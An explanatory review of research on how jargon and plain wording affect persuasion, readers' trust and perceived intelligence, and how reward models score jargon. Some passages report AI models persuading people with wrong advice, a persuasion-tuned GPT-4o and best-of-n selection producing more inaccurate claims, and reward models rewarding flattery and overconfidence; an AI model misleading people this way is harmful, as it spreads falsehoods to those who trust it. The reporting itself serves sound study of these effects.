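People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude was more persuasive than the humans, so it helped quiz takers more when it was truthful and harmed them more when it was not. As the quiz went on, people followed Claude's wrong advice less often, but their willingness to follow its correct advice didn't clearly change.

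Claude's messages were also more complex, with a reading level of grade 8.2 compared with 3.5 for the humans' messages. Liu and colleagues suggest that the sophisticated style may have signalled expertise. That is possible, but grade 8 is not difficult for most adults, and the humans scored so low largely because they typed short fragments. DeepSeek v3, a second model, also wrote more complex messages than the humans (grade 7.1) and used a larger share of difficult words than Claude, but people did not follow its advice significantly more often overall than the humans' advice.

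Liu and colleagues tested several features that might explain Claude's advantage, but readability wasn't one of them. When they considered the features together, only the use of words that express certainty, like "completely" and "totally", was still linked to the advantage. The analysis was exploratory, and these words may be a proxy for something else about Claude's style. But a writer can sound certain without jargon, as in "this is completely wrong".

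A much larger study suggests that arguments persuade more when they contain more information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Across the study's eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

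A model's arguments can be harder to read and still persuade, perhaps because readers are responding to the facts in them. Facts bring names, figures and technical terms, which make the text score as harder to read. If readers are responding to the facts, a model could persuade them even better by stating the same facts in plainer words. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the difficulty of the wording, so their study can't show whether plainer words would persuade more.

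When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information to persuade people, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model to make things up increased its false claims but didn't significantly increase persuasion.

They also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies. This made the open models they tested more persuasive by 2.3 points and added about one claim per conversation, but the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained on changes in the opinions of people who mostly had no way to check the claims during the conversation.

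## Simplified science summaries: more trusted, judged less intelligent

Readers can accept a claim without thinking highly of the person who made it, so we can learn little from persuasion studies about how wording affects a writer's reputation. *From complexity to clarity* (2024), by the communication researcher David Markowitz, reports two experiments in which readers separately rated the writer's intelligence, credibility and trustworthiness. Simpler science summaries made their writers seem slightly less intelligent but, in the first experiment, also more credible and trustworthy.

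### Where the summaries came from

Markowitz took his texts from the general science journal PNAS, whose authors write a technical abstract and a short lay summary, called a significance statement. The language model GPT-4 wrote new lay summaries from 800 of the abstracts. The prompt followed the journal's guidance for authors: make the research clear to a scientist from another field, avoid numbers, measurements and acronyms unless necessary, and use no more than 120 words. The prompt contained no instruction to use common words or short sentences.

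To measure how simple each text was, Markowitz combined three scores:

simplicity = z(common words) + z(reading ease) − z(analytic style)

Here z is how many standard deviations a text is above the average. "Common words" is the percentage of the text's words that appear in a dictionary of everyday English. "Reading ease" is the Flesch Reading Ease score, where higher means easier. "Analytic style" rises with articles and prepositions and falls with pronouns, adverbs, conjunctions and some other kinds of words. Markowitz counts an analytic style as complex, but text in this style can also be simple. For example, "The key to the door of the house" consists of five articles and prepositions and three simple nouns.

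| Average score | Abstracts (34,584) | Authors' lay summaries (34,584) | GPT-4's lay summaries (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common words | 67.8% | 69.8% | 75.5% |
| Reading ease | 12.5 | 13.0 | 17.6 |
| Analytic style | 94.3 | 92.3 | 92.7 |

Researchers' own lay summaries were barely simpler than their abstracts. The average lay summary scores about 0.14 + 0.02 + 0.15 = 0.31 on the formula when abstracts and lay summaries are pooled, and reading ease contributes only 0.02 of that. GPT-4's summaries used words that were more common and were easier to read, but their style was much the same. Even these summaries were hard to read by the reading-ease formula. For comparison, *Administrative Science Quarterly*, the least readable of Armstrong's ten management journals, scored 20.2.

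The average gap between GPT-4's summaries and the authors' was therefore modest, but Markowitz chose the pairs with the largest gaps in common words for his experiments. The first experiment (Study 2) used the top five of the 800 pairs. *Science Written by Generative AI is Perceived as Less Intelligent* (2024), an earlier version of the article, gives the scores for these five pairs. On average, common words made up 81% of GPT-4's versions and 54% of the authors', a gap almost five times as large as in the full set.

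Most of this extra gap came from the human summaries. The five used were about two standard deviations below the average for authors' summaries, while the GPT-4 summaries were about one standard deviation above GPT-4's average. The experiment therefore compares fairly typical GPT-4 summaries with some of the most jargon-laden ones that PNAS authors wrote.

### Separate ratings and the average that hides them

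In Study 2, 274 American adults each read three summaries on different topics. For each topic, they were randomly shown either GPT-4's version or the authors', so nobody saw both. Markowitz told them to base their judgments on "how the summary is written", which probably made wording matter more than it would to someone reading for the science. In Study 3, which also tested comprehension, 250 new participants each read five summaries drawn from the 20 pairs with the largest gaps, presumably including the original five.

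The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The last two rows show how strongly participants agreed that a human or an AI wrote the summary.

| Rating | Study 2, simple | Study 2, complex | p | Study 3, simple | Study 3, complex | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 5.00 | 5.15 | 0.010 | 5.07 | 5.24 | below 0.001 |
| Credibility | 4.72 | 4.47 | below 0.001 | 4.81 | 4.73 | 0.099 |
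| Trustworthiness | 4.70 | 4.42 | below 0.001 | 4.71 | 4.64 | 0.146 |
| Average of these three | 4.81 | 4.68 | 0.015 | 4.86 | 4.87 | 0.955 |
| Written by a human | 4.80 | 4.29 | below 0.001 | 4.58 | 4.27 | below 0.001 |
| Written by AI | 3.68 | 4.10 | below 0.001 | 3.90 | 4.08 | 0.012 |

The difference in perceived intelligence is small, at 0.15 points in Study 2 and 0.17 in Study 3. In Study 2 that is about a seventh of a standard deviation. If we picked one rating of each kind at random, the writer of the complex summary would be rated more intelligent about 54% of the time. Readers rated GPT-4's summaries 1.5 points less complex, so a large difference in how hard the text seemed made very little difference to how intelligent the writer seemed. Both kinds of writer scored well above the middle of the scale.

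The gains in credibility and trustworthiness were larger in Study 2 but mostly disappeared in Study 3. Markowitz suggests this is because the 20 pairs in Study 3 differed less in wording than the top five used in Study 2. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap in rated complexity shrank by about a quarter, from 1.5 points to 1.1, while the gain in trustworthiness shrank by three quarters and the gap in intelligence didn't shrink at all. His other suggestion, that the effect depends on the subject, seems more likely. With only five pairs in Study 2, one or two unusual ones could have produced much of the gain. The lower intelligence ratings are therefore better established than the higher trust.

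Markowitz also averaged the three ratings into an index of "author perceptions". In Study 3, the simple version scored 0.17 points lower on intelligence but 0.08 and 0.07 points higher on the other two ratings. These differences nearly cancel out, so the index is almost identical for the two versions (p = 0.955). In Study 2, the gains were larger than the loss, so the index is higher for the simple version and doesn't show that it was rated lower on intelligence.

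He justified the index with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely a set of ratings go together. For *k* ratings with an average correlation of *r*, a standard version is

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In the earlier version's data, credibility and trustworthiness correlated at 0.84, and intelligence correlated at 0.65 with each of them. The average is 0.71, so alpha is (3 × 0.71) / (1 + 2 × 0.71) = 0.88. That is high, but a high correlation doesn't show that a change in wording moves all three ratings in the same direction. The same was true of the ratings that Tracy and colleagues averaged. Credibility and trustworthiness were also nearly interchangeable here, so the index comes close to counting trust twice.

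The published article's subtitle is "How AI enhances perceptions of scientists and the public's understanding of science". The claim about perceptions of scientists is hard to reconcile with Study 3, where the overall index didn't change.

### Clarity and complexity

The correlations also suggest why simpler summaries made writers seem more trustworthy but less intelligent. The clearer readers found a text, the more credible (0.32) and trustworthy (0.33) they tended to find its writer, while perceived complexity was almost unrelated to either rating (0.03 and 0.01). Perceived intelligence rose slightly with both clarity (0.16) and complexity (0.21), even though readers tended to find complex texts less clear (−0.55).

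Clarity and complexity therefore partly conceal each other's relationship with intelligence. The standard formula for predicting a rating from two related measures separates them. For complexity, the weight is

(0.21 + 0.16 × 0.55) / (1 − 0.55²) = 0.43

and for clarity it is 0.39. In other words, readers were most impressed by writers who seemed to be explaining something complicated and doing it clearly. GPT-4's summaries gained on clarity and lost on complexity, and the small drop in perceived intelligence may be what was left over.

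These are only correlations, and some people give high ratings to everything, which would inflate both weights. Still, they are some evidence that a writer could avoid the penalty by keeping the difficult ideas and explaining them better.

### Comprehension

Participants in Study 3 seem to have understood the simple summaries better, although the evidence comes mainly from the second of two tests. In the first, they answered a multiple-choice question, written by another language model, that could be answered from either version. Markowitz's table gives averages of 0.61 for the simple version and 0.40 for the complex one. These appear to be log-odds, which would mean that about 65% and 60% of answers were correct. The difference was not significant (p = 0.11).

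In the second test, participants summarised the research in their own words, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored the accuracy of what they wrote. The average score was 0.92 after simple summaries and 0.72 after complex ones (p < 0.001). The scoring models weren't told which version a participant had read. But participants probably borrowed phrases from the text, and OpenAI's models may have given higher scores to phrases that another OpenAI model had written, so human markers would have been a useful check.

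### Who readers thought wrote the summaries

Participants were more inclined to think that AI had written the complex summaries than the simple ones, although scientists had written all of them. Even for the complex version, the average participant in both experiments leaned slightly towards a human writer. ASBMB's *Can AI help people trust scientists?*, which Markowitz wrote for general readers, overstates the difference by saying that participants thought AI wrote the complex summaries and humans wrote the simple ones. It also leaves out the lower intelligence ratings and the weaker trust results in Study 3.

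Suspicion of AI can't explain why the complex summaries got higher ratings for intelligence. Readers who suspected AI gave lower ratings for intelligence as well as trust, so suspicion should have lowered the ratings of the complex summaries. The differences in Study 2 also remained when Markowitz controlled for whether readers suspected AI.

Assessors in a small medical trial made similar mistakes. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) compared ChatGPT and human lay summaries of 18 reviews of medical evidence. Assessors found the ChatGPT summaries easier to read, giving them a median rating of 10 out of 10, compared with 8 for the human ones. They mistook a ChatGPT summary for human work in 57% of assessments, identified it correctly in 20%, and declined to guess in the rest. The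 trial had 13 assessors, and two of them, who were also co-authors, made about half of the assessments.

Specialists can also draw conclusions about a writer from how plain the wording is. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed machine-learning abstracts to 69 people with relevant training and asked about half of them to guess whether a person or a language model wrote each one. Their guesses were no better than chance. One participant attributed "unnecessarily complicated phrases" to a language model when a human had written them, and another thought an abstract was clear because a "well educated researcher" wrote it, when it came from a model. These are individual comments, and other participants relied on different clues, such as missing results.

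There is some basis for treating complexity as a sign of AI writing, because language models sometimes write harder text than people do. *Not too long do read* (2025) reports that very short summaries of papers by several models scored as harder to read on readability formulas than both human summaries and the original abstracts. *When Students Write with AI* (2026) gives an example of needless complexity, "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop", which AI coined for an ordinary design process. But *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?* (2026) reports the opposite for English texts expressing emotions. The human texts were harder, averaging 9.8 on the Gunning Fog Index, compared with 3.6 for those by the Chinese model DeepSeek.

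Markowitz selected pairs in which the human version was much harder to read, so participants who relied on complexity were bound to do badly. His results show that people associate complexity with AI, but not how often that association misleads them elsewhere.

### Differences in content

The two versions of a summary differed in more than wording. GPT-4 saw only the abstract, while the authors knew the whole paper and chose what to include. In an invented example, an author might write "Loss of the enzyme SIRT9 in hepatocytes impairs lipid oxidation", and GPT-4 might write "A missing protein can stop the liver from burning fat properly". The second sentence uses easier words, but it also leaves out the name of the protein and the type of cell. A reader who thinks the first writer is more intelligent may be responding to the specific knowledge rather than the vocabulary.

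Markowitz checked for differences in content, but his checks don't settle this. GPT-4's summaries used simpler language overall even after he controlled for eight broad themes and for words about emotion, thinking, politics and the body. But the two versions in each pair were about the same research, so broad topics were never the main worry. He also applied these controls to the language scores, not to readers' ratings.

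A better check would be to count the separate facts in each version. *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose* (2026) describes how to do this by having a language model break a text into individual facts, and notes that complex language often carries more information. Researchers could then compare versions that contain the same facts. They would also need complex summaries written by AI and simple ones written by people, because GPT-4 wrote all the simple summaries in Markowitz's experiments. Another GPT-4 habit, such as stressing the benefits of the research, could also have affected the ratings.

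### Why Oppenheimer found the opposite

Oppenheimer found that readers judged writers less intelligent when their texts were harder to read. When he replaced the long words in a dissertation abstract with shorter ones, readers rated its author 0.54 points higher. His experiments differed from Markowitz's in several ways.

| | Oppenheimer's wording experiments | Markowitz's Studies 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
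| Readers in each experiment | 39 to 85 | 274 and 250 |
| Who they were | Stanford undergraduates | US adults with an average age of about 37 |
| Texts each person judged | 1 | 3 or 5 |
| Kind of text | Admissions essays, philosophy, a sociology abstract | Lay summaries of scientific papers |
| Source of the difference | A thesaurus or a different translator | Separate summaries by the authors and GPT-4 |

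The dissertation result and Study 3 differ by about 0.7 points. Small experiments can get the direction of an effect wrong, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in 100. This calculation allows for variation between readers but not between texts, and Oppenheimer used a single abstract. It is quite possible that simplifying makes the writer seem more intelligent for some abstracts and less intelligent for others.

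Judging several texts in a row could also have changed the result. Wänke and Hansen argue that ease matters most when it changes from one item to the next, which should have made simple summaries more appealing after hard ones. That would explain the higher trust but not the lower intelligence ratings. Those may arise because a reader who sees a simple summary after a technical one concludes that the second scientist works on something easier. Markowitz has made his data public, so if they record the order of the texts, someone could look at each participant's first rating alone.

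Genre alone is not a very good explanation. Readers may forgive difficult writing in science because they expect it, but they presumably expect it in a dissertation abstract too.

The most plausible explanation is that the subject required most of the PNAS authors' difficult words. A biologist who names an enzyme is using the necessary term, and readers can reasonably attribute the difficulty to biology. Oppenheimer, by contrast, studied needless complexity, and his readers knew enough to see that many of the long words in the admissions essays were wrong. Markowitz's readers reported understanding only about half of what they read (taking the middle of the scale as half), so they would have had trouble telling a necessary term from a pretentious one.

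The dissertation abstract doesn't fit this explanation perfectly, because some of the jargon Oppenheimer removed was needed. A proper test would give the same readers summaries that differ only in whether they use necessary terms, needless terms or plain words, and would include both experts and laypeople.

### Later studies with other models and expert readers

No one seems to have repeated Markowitz's question about the writer's intelligence with another language model or with experts. Later researchers have mostly asked about the text. Readers have usually found the AI versions easier but haven't always trusted them more.

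In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients each compared a radiologist's report with a ChatGPT summary of it, without knowing which was which. Among the 31 patients who saw reports on simple cases, the summaries scored 1.19 points higher for readability and ease of understanding, but trustworthiness did not differ significantly (p = 0.23). This resembles Study 3 more than Study 2.

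Akpinar and colleagues come closest to a test with experts. Their participants, most of whom had doctorates or the equivalent, rated abstracts written by people, generated by the model Llama 3.1 8B, or written by people and edited by the model. The researchers report that readers liked the edited abstracts best, including for trustworthiness, clarity and conciseness. But the study's estimates show that the edited abstracts scored lowest on conciseness and that the differences in clarity were not significant.

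Telling readers about the AI's role may have mattered more than the wording. On a scale from −2 to 2, readers who knew who had written the abstracts gave average trust ratings of 0.83 to the edited ones, 0.78 to the human ones and 0.54 to the generated ones. Among readers who didn't know, the order reversed: the generated abstracts averaged 0.51, the human ones 0.38 and the edited ones 0.28, though none was reliably above neutral. Readers who knew may have been endorsing the idea of a human author with AI help.

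Scientists outside a paper's field seem to welcome simpler text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from several scientific and technical fields preferred a language model's simplified summary for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But August, Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *Know Your Audience* that readers who already knew the topic tended to ignore some details in very plain summaries, such as a study's limitations.

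## AI answers with and without jargon, compared by people and reward models

Unlike Markowitz's readers, raters who compare AI answers usually just choose the better answer and don't rate its writer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested how jargon affects such choices by giving people and reward models pairs of answers to the same question, one with much more jargon than the other. People usually chose the plainer answer, while the reward models scored the jargon version higher about half the time. The researchers also tested length, list formatting, flattery and vagueness this way.

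### Making pairs that differ mainly in jargon

Ordinary AI answers that contain technical terms also tend to differ from plainer ones in length, detail and accuracy. To isolate jargon, the researchers had the language model GPT-4o produce each pair in three steps:

1. GPT-4o answered the question.
2. It rewrote the answer using "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon".
3. It rewrote the jargon version in simple, common language.

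They compared only the second and third texts. The double rewrite comes from *RATE* (2024), a method for measuring what reward models respond to. A language model that rewrites a text often makes changes nobody asked for, such as altering the tone. If only one of the two answers were a rewrite, a judge might react to those changes instead of the jargon.

The paper illustrates the difference with a question about the health benefits of exercise. The plain answer is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the jargon version, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". The first phrase is needlessly complex, since it means little more than keeping blood pressure steady. The second changes the content slightly. It adds that exercise promotes the breakdown of fat in fat cells (adipocyte lipolysis),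 and "normalization" is a stronger claim than helping to maintain a healthy weight.

GPT-4o also had more freedom with jargon than with some of the other features. The researchers told it to change nothing else when they wanted a longer or more structured answer, but not when they wanted more or less jargon. Instead, they asked for the jargon version to suit "technically proficient" readers and the plain one to suit non-experts. Which answer in a pair is better therefore depends partly on whether the person asking is an expert.

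### People's choices and reward models' scores

The jargon test used 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. Three people from a pool of 300 fluent English speakers in the US and UK judged each pair of answers. The researchers didn't select them for knowledge of the topics. Each person chose an answer or "Tie" and wrote a short reason, and the majority decided the result.

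The researchers scored the same pairs using four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same preference data from the AI company Skywork. They also asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) which answer in each pair was better.

The paper uses two measures. For pair *i*, let Δs_i be the reward model's score for the jargon version minus its score for the plain one, and let h_i be 1 if most people chose the jargon version and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

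skew = (1/N) Σ 1(Δs_i > 0)

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1(Δs_i > 0) − h_i|

where 1(Δs_i > 0) equals 1 if the jargon version scored higher and 0 if it didn't. Skew is therefore how often the jargon version scores higher, and miscalibration is how often the reward model disagrees with the human majority. (Statisticians usually use "miscalibration" for something else, namely predicted probabilities that don't match how often things happen.)

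Most people preferred the jargon version in 20.9% of pairs. The reward models gave it the higher score in 47.5% of pairs, on average.

The problem with jargon was that the reward models showed almost no preference for or against it overall, while most people disliked it. In the abstract, models are reported to prefer the exaggerated feature more than 60% of the time, but that figure covers all five features, including list formatting, which they preferred 89.5% of the time.

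The reward models' choices also differed from the human majority's on more than half of the jargon pairs, so their scores didn't help predict which version people would prefer. Random choices would have differed on about half of the pairs, and choosing the plain answer every time would have differed on only 20.9%.

People's dislike of jargon was less uniform than the jargon version's 20.9% win rate suggests. The researchers left out pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split, and the jargon version won 19 of the remaining 91. They report an agreement rate of 77.3%, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds, which implies 29 unanimous votes and 62 split ones. If every dissenting vote went to the other answer rather than to "Tie", the jargon versions received between 30% and 44% of individual votes. Taking the majority of three votes makes a moderate preference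 look stronger. If each rater independently chose the plain answer 70% of the time, the majority would choose it 78% of the time.

Several things about the test favoured the plain answers. Raters saw both versions together, so they could tell when the jargon added nothing. They also had to justify their choice, and "it was easier to understand" is an easy reason to give. Many of them presumably knew little about the subject. Experts might have chosen jargon more often, although lawyers understand legalese and still dislike it. The choices don't measure how intelligent raters thought the writer was, because a rater could have been impressed by the phrase about adipocytes and still preferred the plain answer.

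The results for the three language-model judges are harder to use, because Bharadwaj and colleagues show the judges' jargon rates only as bars on a chart. They write that these judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. GPT-4o also judged answers that it had written itself.

### Jargon in the training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the Skywork data for the source of the reward models' scores. They had GPT-4o label whether each answer in a sample of 2,500 pairs contained jargon.

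| | Rejected answer has jargon | Rejected answer has no jargon |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer has jargon | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| Chosen answer has no jargon | 14.1% | 40.2% |

Only pairs in which one answer had jargon and the other didn't can show a preference. In these pairs, the answer with jargon was chosen 16.8 / (16.8 + 14.1) = 54.4% of the time. With about 770 such pairs, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 51% to 58%. This slight preference for jargon is the opposite of what people showed when jargon was isolated.

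One possible explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise or detail. Suppose someone asks why their knee clicks. One answer says that many things can cause it, and the other explains that gas bubbles can form in the synovial fluid, which lubricates the joint. A rater who picks the second answer for its explanation also picks the one with jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed jargon more once the answers no longer differed in other ways.

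Length shows the same kind of reversal. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 AI answers that 1,396 people had rated on a 100-point scale. Among answers to the same prompt, an answer that was one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, with other measured features held constant. People also tended to find longer answers more factual and informative. But when Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o lengthen answers without otherwise changing them, most people preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of pairs. People seem to like extra length that adds information and dislike padding. Jargon could easily work the same way, but this is only an analogy, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure jargon.

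Another, simpler explanation is that people didn't make most of the choices in the Skywork data. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferred answers as "human-chosen", but Liu, Zeng and colleagues, who assembled the data, report in *Skywork-Reward* (2024) that people labelled 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs, or 17%. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504, and a reward model called ArmoRM labelled the remaining 59,539. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version, from which Skywork had removed 4,957 of the ArmoRM pairs, but this raises the human share only to 18%.

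Even that overstates how much the data reflects people's taste in wording. Nearly half of the human-labelled pairs come from a safety dataset, where people labelled which requests were harmful and which answers were refusals. A fixed rule then marked refusal as the preferred answer to harmful requests and compliance as the preferred answer to harmless ones. Only about 9% of the pairs, those from HelpSteer2, are based on people's ratings of how helpful the answers were.

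The 54.4% therefore mostly reflects ArmoRM's preferences. For the pairs that ArmoRM labelled, a language model wrote five answers to each question, and ArmoRM scored them. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. People may not have preferred the answers with jargon. Recalculating the percentage for the HelpSteer2 pairs alone would be a simple way to check.

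The subject matter also makes the percentage hard to interpret. About half of the ArmoRM pairs are maths problems and another 14% concern programming. A correct solution to a calculus problem will often contain terms like "derivative", and a poor one may leave them out. GPT-4o's yes-or-no labels don't distinguish necessary terms from needless ones. GPT-4o could also see which answer had been chosen when it labelled each pair, and this could have influenced the labels.

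The reward models' treatment of jargon may come from the language models they were built from, rather than from the preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that some preferences carry over in this way. Reward models built from Meta's Llama models favoured language about agency, while those built from Google's Gemma models favoured language about communion, or connection with others. Two of the four reward models in the jargon test were built from Llama and two from Gemma. Since all four had the same preference data, a consistent difference between the two families would suggest that the starting model matters. The main results of the jargon test average the four together, which hides any such difference.

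### How training could amplify a small preference

A preference of 54.4% sounds too small to matter, but training a language model on the reward model's scores can greatly amplify it. To see how, suppose the reward model has learned exactly this preference. The standard formula, called Bradley–Terry, turns the gap between two answers' rewards into a probability:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

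For this probability to be 0.544, the answer with jargon must have a reward that is higher by

ln(0.544 / 0.456) = 0.176.

Developers often train the language model to earn a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from a reference model, which is usually the model they started with. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy (the trained model's probabilities of giving each answer) is then

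policy ∝ reference × exp(reward / β)

With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.176 multiplies the odds of jargon by exp(1.76), or about 5.8. If the reference model used jargon in 20% of its answers, the trained model would use it in

(0.20 × 5.84) / (0.20 × 5.84 + 0.80) = 0.59,

or about 59% of them.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. With β = 1 the share would rise only to 23%, and with β = 0.05 it would reach about 90%. Even with β fixed at 0.1, the share could be anywhere from about 26% to 86% because the 54.4% is uncertain.

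The calculation also assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, that answers with and without jargon would otherwise earn the same reward, and that jargon adds the same 0.176 whatever the question. The last assumption fits the experiment badly, because the jargon version scored higher in only 47.5% of pairs. If jargon always earned a bonus, that version would have scored higher in nearly every pair, except where the rewrite changed something else that mattered.

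If a language model could give either version of an answer, and training made it always give the one with the higher score, it would use jargon for 47.5% of questions like these, whereas the human majority wanted it for 20.9%. A reward model that doesn't favour jargon on average can therefore still lead to too much of it, if it scores jargon higher on questions where people would rather have a plain answer.

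### Retraining the reward models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the reward models with a small amount of extra training. They took pairs from the Skywork data in which neither answer contained jargon and had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer, keeping the original chosen answer as the preferred one. They trained the reward models on 750 of these pairs, plus 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena to keep the mixture realistic.

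After retraining, the jargon version scored higher in about 22% of the test pairs, down from 47.5% and close to the human figure of 20.9%. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 17.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 3 to 31 points). Retraining on jargon, length and vagueness together cut disagreement on jargon by almost as much, 15.1 points.

Retraining reduced the models' disagreement with people from just over 50% of the pairs to about a third. But two judges who each chose jargon about 21% or 22% of the time, on unrelated questions, would disagree about as often. The reward models seem to have learned how often people prefer jargon but not on which questions. Always choosing the plain answer would have matched the majority more often than the retrained models did.

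In the new training pairs, jargon is always in the losing answer, so a reward model can learn to penalise jargon in general but not to penalise it only when it's needless. Someone asking a technical question may need the technical terms, and the retrained models might penalise an answer for using them. A better set would include pairs in which the answer with more jargon is the better one. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the same instruction to create jargon for training and for testing, so the models may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style of jargon.

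The retrained models did about as well as before on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models choose the better of two answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that this is only a coarse check. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) say in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that RewardBench is no longer useful for the best reward models, because they score above 95% and can exploit quirks such as how the maths answers are formatted. The test could easily miss it if retraining had made the models worse at scoring technical answers.

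Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five strong newer reward models in *One Bias After Another* and found that they still had biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. The models also favoured the styles of particular language models. The paper's summary does not list jargon as a bias.

### Complexity in the HelpSteer ratings

Another way to deal with needless jargon is to tell raters how to treat it before they start labeling. The chip company Nvidia has done this for its HelpSteer datasets, though its view of complexity has changed.

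For the *HelpSteer* dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had raters score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A complex answer required deep expertise to write, while anyone competent in the language could write a simple one. The researchers thought complexity might make an answer more helpful "because people tend to trust experts more". This is a reasonable guess, but it largely equates expertise with difficult language. A doctor may need years of training to write a simple and accurate explanation.

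Complexity had a weak positive correlation with helpfulness (0.24), but most of this probably has little to do with raters liking complexity. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.85 and alone accounts for about 72.7% of the variation in helpfulness (0.8525 squared). Correctness, complexity and the other two ratings together account for 73.0%, so once we know how correct an answer is, knowing its complexity barely helps predict how helpful raters found it.

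The correlation fell to 0.18 in the next dataset, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). They interpret the drop as a sign that complexity influenced raters less, and welcome it because a reward model would be less likely to reward complexity for its own sake. But the questions and the models that wrote the answers had also changed, and the answers varied less in complexity, which tends to lower a correlation. Raters also agreed much less about complexity than about helpfulness (0.43 compared with 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement).

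HelpSteer2 is the part of the Skywork data with people's helpfulness ratings, so the 0.18 correlation weakly suggests that people slightly favoured complex answers there too. But the correlation combines answers to different questions, and difficult questions may get answers that are both more complex and better. Comparing two answers to the same question would avoid this problem.

For HelpSteer3-Preference, a 2025 set of more than 40,000 comparisons, Nvidia had raters score the complexity of each answer's language from 1 to 5. Children under six can understand a level 1 answer, while a level 5 answer requires deep expertise. Level 5 also covers "elevated language", so an ornate answer could count as complex even without jargon.

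When raters then chose between two answers, complexity came last of five priorities, after helpfulness, correctness, clarity and length. Under the guidelines, it should normally have "no direct impact on preference ranking", but it can matter indirectly. Raters should mark an answer down for clarity if it is so technical that an average adult would struggle with it and a much more accessible answer was possible. If someone explicitly asks for a PhD-level answer, one that covers only basic ideas should lose points for correctness. If two answers are equal in every other respect, raters may choose the level of complexity they prefer.

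These rules are sensible because they penalise needless complexity but not technical terms that the question calls for. But raters have to guess what an average adult would understand, which may be hard for the specialists who judged the science questions. The labels also partly reflect Nvidia's rules, so they show less about what people spontaneously like, though this may be good if the aim is to train a useful model. Testing a reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference on Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon pairs would help show whether the instructions make a difference.

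### Letting readers choose the level

No single level of complexity suits everyone, whether it is set through instructions or retraining. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Indu Panigrahi and Tal August let readers choose the level themselves. They asked 16 people, mostly from research and technical backgrounds, to explore scientific topics they knew little about, spending 15 minutes with an ordinary chat interface and 15 minutes with one that had a slider. The slider switched between five versions of an answer, which GPT-5 mini had written for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher.

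Thirteen of the 16 participants valued the slider. The same number found the ordinary chat answers inconsistent in complexity, sometimes with too much information or jargon and sometimes with too little. Seven told the ordinary chatbot what level of complexity they wanted, and four of them hadn't yet seen the slider, so they can't have got the idea from it.

When they lowered the complexity, all 16 wanted less jargon, 13 also wanted less information, and 12 wanted a shorter answer.

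The study was small, and its participants were unusually familiar with technical writing. It shows that readers want to be able to change the level of an answer, not that they prefer simple answers. This is a problem for a reward model that gives an answer the same score whoever is reading. If half of readers want the technical version and half want the plain one, the model can do no better than score the two about equally, and every reader will often get the version they didn't want. A system that used each reader's chosen level could avoid this.

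Language models would also have to produce the levels reliably. Panigrahi and August had several models answer each of 98 scientific questions in five versions, and measured jargon by the share of words not on the Dale-Chall list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning did best, but it increased this share at all four steps for only 46% of the questions. GPT-5.1 did so for 5%, about the rate expected if each step were a coin toss.

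That comparison makes GPT-5.1 look worse than it was. It increased the share of unfamiliar words for 95% of questions from the college student's version to the junior PhD student's, but for only 28% from the postdoctoral researcher's to the senior researcher's. It was strange to ask for that last increase, because a senior researcher has little need for more jargon than a postdoctoral researcher. When Panigrahi and August used levels that ranged from a child to an expert, the best model got every step right for 80% of the questions, though GPT-5.1 still did so for only 18%.

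## Ornate and unusual AI writing in front of raters

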